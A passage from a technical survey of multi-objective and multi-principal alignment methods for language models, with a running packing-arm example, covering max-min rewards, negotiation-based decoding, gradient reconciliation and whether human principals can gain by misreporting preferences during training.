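Maximizing the reward of the worst-served group is closely related to maximizing a weighted sum, as *MPO* (2025), a paper on mixing separately trained language models, explains. A weighted average of the rewards can never be lower than the smallest of them, so the smallest reward equals the lowest weighted sum that any choice of weights can give. The best policy for the worst-served group is therefore also the best policy for some weighted sum, which makes it a weighted product of the groups' own policies. The right weights are those that make the best achievable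 score lowest. Similarly, the packing arm's best weighted score is lowest, at about 6.45, when the manager's weight is 4/11, and the max-min mixture of Q and S gives each principal the same 6.45.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, with one group that wanted positive sentiment and another that wanted brevity, and on Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's reply. Compared with ordinary training on a single reward, the method raised win rates by more than 16% on average and more than 33% for minority groups, without harming the majority.

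The rewards in this test represent groups, but the researchers defined the groups and what each one wanted. The test therefore shows that training on a single reward can leave out a minority with clear and consistent wishes, and that the max-min rule can correct this. Groups of real annotators overlap, and their members disagree with each other, which would make both the groups and the gains harder to detect.

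### Objectives as negotiating parties

Two methods from 2026 describe the objectives as parties to a negotiation, though the parties are attributes rather than people. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) borrows a model from economics in which several principals offer payments to one agent. A player for each objective $j$ offers an incentive $y^j$ for each possible next token, up to the token's reward $q^j$ times a user-set weight $w^j$. The language model then multiplies each token's original probability by $\exp(Y/\tau)$, where $Y$ is the sum of the token's incentives and $\tau$ controls how close the new probabilities stay to the originals.

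Each player gives up the incentive it offers, so it offers less than the token is worth to it. Suppose two tokens start at 50% each, $\tau$ is 1, and the first token is worth 4 points under a single player's objective. Offering all 4 points would raise the token's probability to 98% but leave the player with no net gain. The offer that maximizes the player's expected net gain is about 0.8 points, which raises the probability to 69%.

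Chen and colleagues prove that the game always leads to a unique policy for the language model, and that this policy maximises the user's weighted sum of rewards minus two penalties, one for departing from the original model and one for making any candidate token much less likely than before. The bargaining therefore changes how far the model moves from the original, while the user's weights still determine the direction. If the objectives belonged to the manager and the engineer, somebody would still have to decide how much each of them counts.

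Tan and colleagues' method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, changes how the model trains. They worry that a cautious algorithm gets stuck where no small step helps every objective, even though accepting a temporary loss on one would lead to a policy that is better for all. Their method therefore discounts an objective's loss when the others gain. If a token is worse than expected for objective $k$, and the others have a combined surplus $S \ge 0$, the loss counts only

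$$\frac{2}{1+e^{S/\tau}}$$

times as much as usual. Suppose that a token is 1 point better than expected for helpfulness and 1.2 points worse for harmlessness, with equal weights and $\tau = 1$. An ordinary weighted sum gives −0.1, so training makes the token less likely. The discount multiplies the loss by 0.54, the sum becomes about 0.18, and training makes the token more likely.

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the judge gave this method 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, an average of 7.49. The next-best method in the comparison averaged 7.13. The discount is reasonable for attributes, since a temporary loss of harmlessness during training hurts nobody if the developers release only the finished model. If the parties were people, the engineer's losses would count for less the more the manager gained, which is the opposite of the max-min rule. Tan and colleagues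 prove that the discount fades as the surplus runs out. But even at a good compromise, single tokens can help one party and hurt another, so the discount may not fade completely in practice.

### When training makes some objectives worse

Equal weights do not ensure that every objective improves. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems for three attributes, accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared nine published methods, five that combine rewards and four that combine gradients. On a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, eight of the nine made answers shorter and clearer while accuracy fell from its peak. The ninth, He and Maghsudi's method, failed to learn.

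The rest of the results do not fit an unavoidable trade-off, although one would look similar. On Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, the same training improved all three objectives with most methods, and only the plain weighted sum reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell on all but one of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Lu and Jiang explain the losses with a simple rule. Let $s$ be the combined score and $r_m$ the reward for objective $m$. After a small training step of size $\eta$, the average of $r_m$ changes by approximately

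$$\eta\, \operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s),$$

where the covariance is taken over the replies that the model currently writes. An objective improves if the replies with high combined scores also tend to do well on that objective, and otherwise it gets worse.

Suppose half of a model's answers are long and correct and half are short and wrong. The long ones score 1 for accuracy, 0 for conciseness and 0.4 for clarity, and the short ones score 0, 1 and 0.6. With equal weights, the averages are 0.47 and 0.53, so training favours the short, wrong answers. A short, correct answer would score higher than both, but training cannot reinforce an answer the model hardly ever writes. This helps explain why the same procedure succeeds on one model and fails on another. Lu and Jiang, who analysed the whole training process, also find that progress can stall when the model gives little probability to the best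 answer.

Something similar could happen to people. If the chatbot's early replies often please the manager and seldom please the engineer, training with equal weights, which seem fair, could make the engineer worse off even if some reply would satisfy both.

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight when the covariance falls below a target. On the mathematics problems, final accuracy was 0.435 with COVER and 0.358 with the plain weighted sum, though accuracy with COVER still ended 0.101 below its peak. The drawback for principals is that, during training, an automatic rule would change the weights they had agreed on.

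### Keeping the training signals apart

Another remedy is to compute a separate gradient for each objective and reconcile the gradients before updating the model. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets developers decide whether the objectives have equal standing. In the earlier packing arm example, the gradients are (3, 1) for the manager and (−1, 1) for the engineer. If the two have equal standing, the method removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. This leaves (2, 2) and (−0.4, 1.2), and a small step along their sum raises the manager's return at a rate of 8 and the engineer's at a rate of 1.6. If the manager has priority, the method changes only the engineer's gradient. The step then raises the manager's return at a rate of 10 and lowers the engineer's at a rate of 0.4.

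With helpfulness and harmlessness given equal standing, the method scored 5.59 on helpfulness, against 5.17 for the best rival, and 6.90 on harmlessness, against 6.46. Surprisingly, more of the gain came from reducing the imbalance between gradients that agreed but differed greatly in size than from resolving conflicts. A larger gradient can come from a larger reward scale, so with several principals the method would partly limit the influence of the one whose rewards are on the largest scale.

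Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, separate the objectives further. Their method, PRISM, trains a policy for each reward, as in the weighted product, and adds a negative policy that learns to write replies that fail on at least one objective. It then combines the policies' logits for each token:

$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k - \gamma z^{-} \quad \text{with } \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

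The subtraction lowers the probability of replies that the negative policy is likely to give. All the policies share one language model and differ in a short learned prefix, which saves memory. Users can change the weights $\alpha_k$ without retraining.

Liang and colleagues argue that reward weights are unreliable because rewards have different scales. Composing policies does not solve this by itself, because a reward with a larger scale still has more influence, as in the weighted product. PRISM standardises each reward within a group of sampled replies, but so does one of the methods they compare it with.

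In Liang and colleagues' tests on science questions, the rewards scored attributes of the answer, including its correctness and format. On a small DeepSeek model, PRISM's overall score was 17.8 points above the best rival's, mostly because far more of its answers had the right format. On a hard set of questions, 81% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with 28% of the best rival's, while accuracy was 33% for PRISM and 31% for the rival. Liang and colleagues report a lead of 8.0 points on a second model, but one of the averages behind that figure does not match its components. Recalculating that average the way they calculate the others reduces the lead to 2.6 points. On a third model, the lead was 0.6 points.

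A correct answer can also have the right format, so these tests involve little real conflict. PRISM also ranked first among the reinforcement learning methods on helpfulness and safety, where the objectives conflict more. With the manager and the engineer, the negative policy would learn to write both the full-speed reply and the slow one, because each reply fails to satisfy one of them. Subtracting that policy would push the chatbot towards the middle reply whatever the weights, so the developers would be building in a preference for compromise before either principal asked for one.

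## Can a principal gain by misreporting?

All of these methods rely on principals to answer honestly. But a principal who knows that the agent will compromise has a reason to exaggerate, much as a seller asks for a high price because the buyer will bargain it down.

Fickinger and colleagues analyse this problem as a multi-principal assistance game. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot shares one person's goals but does not know them at first, so the person benefits from teaching it accurately. In the multi-principal version, the robot maximises a welfare function such as the sum of everyone's rewards, while each person tries to maximise only their own reward. The manager and the engineer may then both gain by misleading the robot about what they want.

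### Gibbard's theorem

A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can benefit from misreporting, whatever the others report. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. With three options, a voter whose favourite has no chance may do better by voting for their second choice.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that incentives to misreport are almost unavoidable when people may have any preferences. A strategyproof procedure, in which nobody can gain by misreporting, must let one person decide alone, always choose between the same two outcomes, or pick at random among rules of these two kinds.

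Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to learning from demonstrations by treating each demonstration as a vote and the robot's resulting behaviour as the outcome. The argument doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm turns demonstrations into behaviour.

The developers of the packing arm could toss a coin to decide whether the manager or the engineer chooses the policy. The manager would honestly name P and the engineer S, since whoever wins the toss gets what they asked for. But on average this is no better than taking turns, and both principals could do better with a mixture of Q and S.

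### How much to exaggerate

Fickinger and colleagues also show how to calculate a profitable lie. They consider a robot that pools everyone's demonstrations and fits one reward function to them by a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. At the best fit, the features of the robot's behaviour, such as its speed, match the average of the $N$ demonstrations. If principal $i$ wants the robot's features to be $\phi^*$, and the others demonstrate $\phi_j$, the best demonstration is therefore

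$$\phi_i = N\phi^* - \sum_{j \ne i} \phi_j.$$

Suppose the only feature is speed, measured as a multiple of the arm's rated speed. The engineer demonstrates 0.2 and the manager wants 0.8. If the manager demonstrates 0.8, the arm runs at 0.5. If he demonstrates 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, it runs at 0.8. If the arm cannot exceed its rated speed, he can demonstrate at most 1, and the arm runs at 0.6.

The engineer can do the same. Once the manager demonstrates 1, the engineer's best reply is to demonstrate 0, which returns the arm's speed to 0.5. This happens to be the honest compromise. But the robot has learned little beyond which of them wants the arm to move faster, so it would also choose 0.5 if the manager wanted only 0.6, when the honest compromise would be 0.4.

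Real demonstrations have many features and must obey the laws of physics. Fickinger and colleagues turn the search for the best misleading demonstration into a least-squares problem over how often to visit each state and take each action there. A computer can solve this in polynomial time, so we can't count on a useful lie being too hard to compute. The calculation requires knowing the other demonstrations, but the manager hardly needs those to realise that he should err on the fast side.

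Whether a principal gains by misreporting depends on how the principals' preferences conflict. In an earlier version of the paper, Fickinger and colleagues tested a demonstrator who cared about only the first two of three features on a 5 × 6 grid. An honest demonstration was best when the other person valued only the first feature, but the solver found a misleading demonstration that did better when the other person valued only the third.

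Their real-world example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. They sent extreme messages, which resembles the manager's exaggeration, but they also sent a great many. Tay is an imperfect example because most of the pranksters probably wanted entertainment rather than a better compromise.

### Demonstrations with real consequences

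People have less reason to lie when they must live with what they demonstrate. If the manager packs real orders while he teaches the arm, an absurdly fast demonstration breaks real boxes. Fickinger and colleagues therefore give each person the objective

$$\beta\, R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\tau_R)\big],$$

where $\tau_i$ is the person's own demonstration, $\tau_R$ is what the robot does afterwards, and $\beta$ is how much the direct results of the demonstration count relative to the robot's behaviour.

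If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, the paper states that every learning procedure is strategyproof when $\beta > M$. Its argument is that a lie loses at least one point, multiplied by $\beta$, and gains at most $M$ points. But the paper defines $M$ as the limit for a single step, and over $T$ steps a lie could gain up to $TM$ points. The safe condition for longer episodes is therefore $\beta > TM$. In the paper's grid world, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when $\beta$ exceeded about 100.

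Smaller consequences can still help, as a voting example shows. Three people choose among three options by plurality, with ties settled at random, and each person's utilities add up to 1. Suppose one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for this voter's second and third choices respectively. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for the second choice makes it win, worth 0.4. If the voter also receives the value of whatever they vote for, so that $\beta = 1$, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Across all possible utilities, Fickinger and colleagues find that the share for which a voter can gain by lying falls from 1/3 at $\beta = 0$ to 1/9 at $\beta = 1$. Repeating the calculation for other values of $\beta$ gives a share of $1/(3+6\beta)$, which shrinks as $\beta$ grows but never reaches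 zero.

A large $\beta$ is unrealistic for most robots, because people usually train a robot to do most of the work. If the manager packs 50 boxes by hand and the arm then packs 50,000, $\beta$ is about 0.001, and the share of manipulable utilities is still almost exactly a third. Pairwise comparisons are worse, because clicking on a clip has no direct consequences.

The condition also fails when some alternatives are almost as good as the best one. For rewards that are not whole numbers, it becomes $\beta > M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between a person's best reward and any lower one. An arm that can run at any speed has no smallest gap, so no value of $\beta$ is large enough. Suppose the manager's loss grows with the square of the distance from his ideal speed of 0.8, both in his demonstration and in the arm's later work. His best demonstration is 0.92 at $\beta = 1$ and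 about 0.81 at $\beta = 10$. He always exaggerates, but an exaggeration of 0.01 would have little effect on the engineer.

Even honest demonstrations can fail to reveal the best compromise. If one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the second action has the highest total value, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot work with each person in turn and carry out an action only the first time that person chooses it. Impatient people then choose actions from best to worst, which reveals their rankings. With $m$ actions, the distortion, or worst-case loss of total utility, grows no faster than $\sqrt{m \log m}$.

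### What separate reward models change

LEMUR's networks are separate, so a false label from the manager cannot corrupt the engineer's reward model. Pooled labels lack this protection, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that the Borda count implicit in pooled training can reward annotators for misreporting. In the earlier example of ten people and three clips, clip y beat clip x by 13 Borda points to 12, although six people preferred x. If two of those six had claimed to prefer the unpopular clip z to y, y would have dropped to 11 points and x would have won.

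A false label can still change the compromise that a welfare function selects. Gibbard's theorem applies to any procedure that turns feedback into behaviour, including one that learns separate rewards and then combines them. The table shows how two lies affect the choice among the five policies for the packing arm. In one, the engineer makes policy Q look worth 3 points to him instead of 5, and in the other, the manager makes policy R look worth 3 points to him instead of 6. The figures in brackets are the true returns to the manager and the engineer.

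| Who lies | Largest product | Highest lower return |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Q (9, 5) | R (6, 6) |
| Engineer, about Q | R (6, 6) | R (6, 6) |
| Manager, about R | Q (9, 5) | Q (9, 5) |
| Both | Q (9, 5) | T (5, 4) |

By lying, the engineer gains a point under the product rule, and the manager gains three under the max-min rule. If both lie, their lies cancel out under the product rule. Under the max-min rule they end up with T, which is worse for both than the policy they would get if neither lied, even though both reward models learned exactly what their teachers told them.

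The engineer can achieve more with a bolder lie. If he makes every policy except S look worth 1 point to him, both rules select S, his favourite. Rescaling each principal's returns to run from 0 to 1 stops this lie from working, because every policy then scores zero under both rules. But a subtler lie can still change the outcome. On rescaled returns, both rules select Q when everyone is honest, but they select R if the engineer makes Q look worth 4 points to him instead of 5.

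Such precise lies are hard to tell through clip comparisons. LEMUR's questions use clips from the exploration phase, so the engineer would have to guess which answers lower the score of a policy that does not exist yet. A crude strategy, such as rejecting every fast clip, is easy, but the policies trained mainly for the engineer would then pursue his false rewards and might hardly move, so S might never appear in the set. If the principals choose by watching the finished policies, the labels affect only which policies they can choose from, so lying about clips becomes less attractive. They could still bluff about which policies they would accept. Adikari and colleagues did not test LEMUR with teachers who lied to gain an advantage.

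### What honesty costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can manipulate two existing methods for learning separate rewards, the pessimistic method by Zhong and colleagues and MaxMin-RLHF. In the paper's example for the pessimistic method, option a gives each of two people half a point, while option b gives the first person three quarters of a point and the second nothing, so a has the higher total. If the first person pretends to dislike the feature that the second values, a appears to be worth nothing to them, and the method selects b.

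In the worst case, one such person can destroy nearly all of a group's welfare by claiming to care intensely about something irrelevant. The manager, for example, might claim to care intensely about the position of a cable that happens to move only under policy P.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem to prove that a strategyproof method, under which nobody can gain by misreporting, achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, where $k$ is the number of people. This can happen when each person has a different favourite, worth 1 point to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all share a second choice worth nearly 1. The shared choice gives an average of nearly 1, but drawing lots among the favourites gives only about $1/k$.

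Their alternative leaves a small incentive to lie. It estimates the weight each person puts on each feature and takes the median across people. If three people put weights of −1, 1 and 2 on speed, the third can raise the average from 0.67 to 6.67 by claiming a weight of 20, but the median remains 1. The method then chooses the policy with the best return under the most pessimistic median that fits the data.

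With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per person, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided the comparisons cover all the policies that a lie might produce. Some incentive remains because errors in the estimates can change the sign of a median. If everyone is honest, the loss of welfare is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. A larger group therefore brings the median closer to the average, but each person has to answer far more questions. Doubling the group requires four times as many comparisons from each person to keep the second term the same.

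These guarantees do not apply well to the packing arm. With two people, the usual median is the average of their reports, so a person can again gain by exaggerating. The method also assumes that the agent can set each feature independently, but the manager and the engineer disagree because the arm cannot combine top speed with the lowest wear.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find that honest reporting is easier to achieve when a system answers many separate questions, each with two possible replies. For each question, their procedure counts which reply each person prefers and ignores how strongly they prefer it. Exaggerating therefore has no effect, and a false vote can only raise the chance of the reply the voter likes less. One version uses the preference of a randomly chosen person on each question,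 and a single model can at least approximately reproduce its average results.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that pooled training is strategyproof if the labels contain no errors, the training questions have the same mix as the questions the model gets in use, and the model chooses between the two replies at random, with the probabilities its scores imply. The two people who lied about clip z gained because the agent always ran the top-ranked of three clips.

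Ignoring strength of preference can reduce total welfare here too. If a large majority mildly prefers one reply and a few people would suffer badly from it, following a randomly chosen person usually harms the few. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss, relative to the best total welfare, can be arbitrarily large. In four datasets of real human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems, the loss was limited because such extreme cases did not arise. Wojtowicz and colleagues start from each person's estimated preferences, so their guarantee does not cover lies that exploit errors in the estimation.

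Payments can discourage misreporting while still taking into account how strongly each principal prefers an outcome. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) describes tests on a version of Llama 2 in which groups that cared about harmlessness or humour could gain by misreporting their rewards. Adding suitable payments made honesty the best strategy. The classic scheme of this kind charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. For the packing arm, summing honest reports selects P. The engineer could gain 7 points by exaggerating until the sum selects S, but he would be charged for the 11 points that the manager loses.

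*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead adjusts each worker's weight so that honest feedback earns more influence or money in the long run. This makes sense for hired workers who all judge the same thing. It is riskier for principals, because a rule that lowers the weight of suspicious answers may penalise someone who honestly wants something unusual. Charging the engineer's budget avoids that risk, but two residents who share a care robot might reasonably refuse to pay for their preferences.
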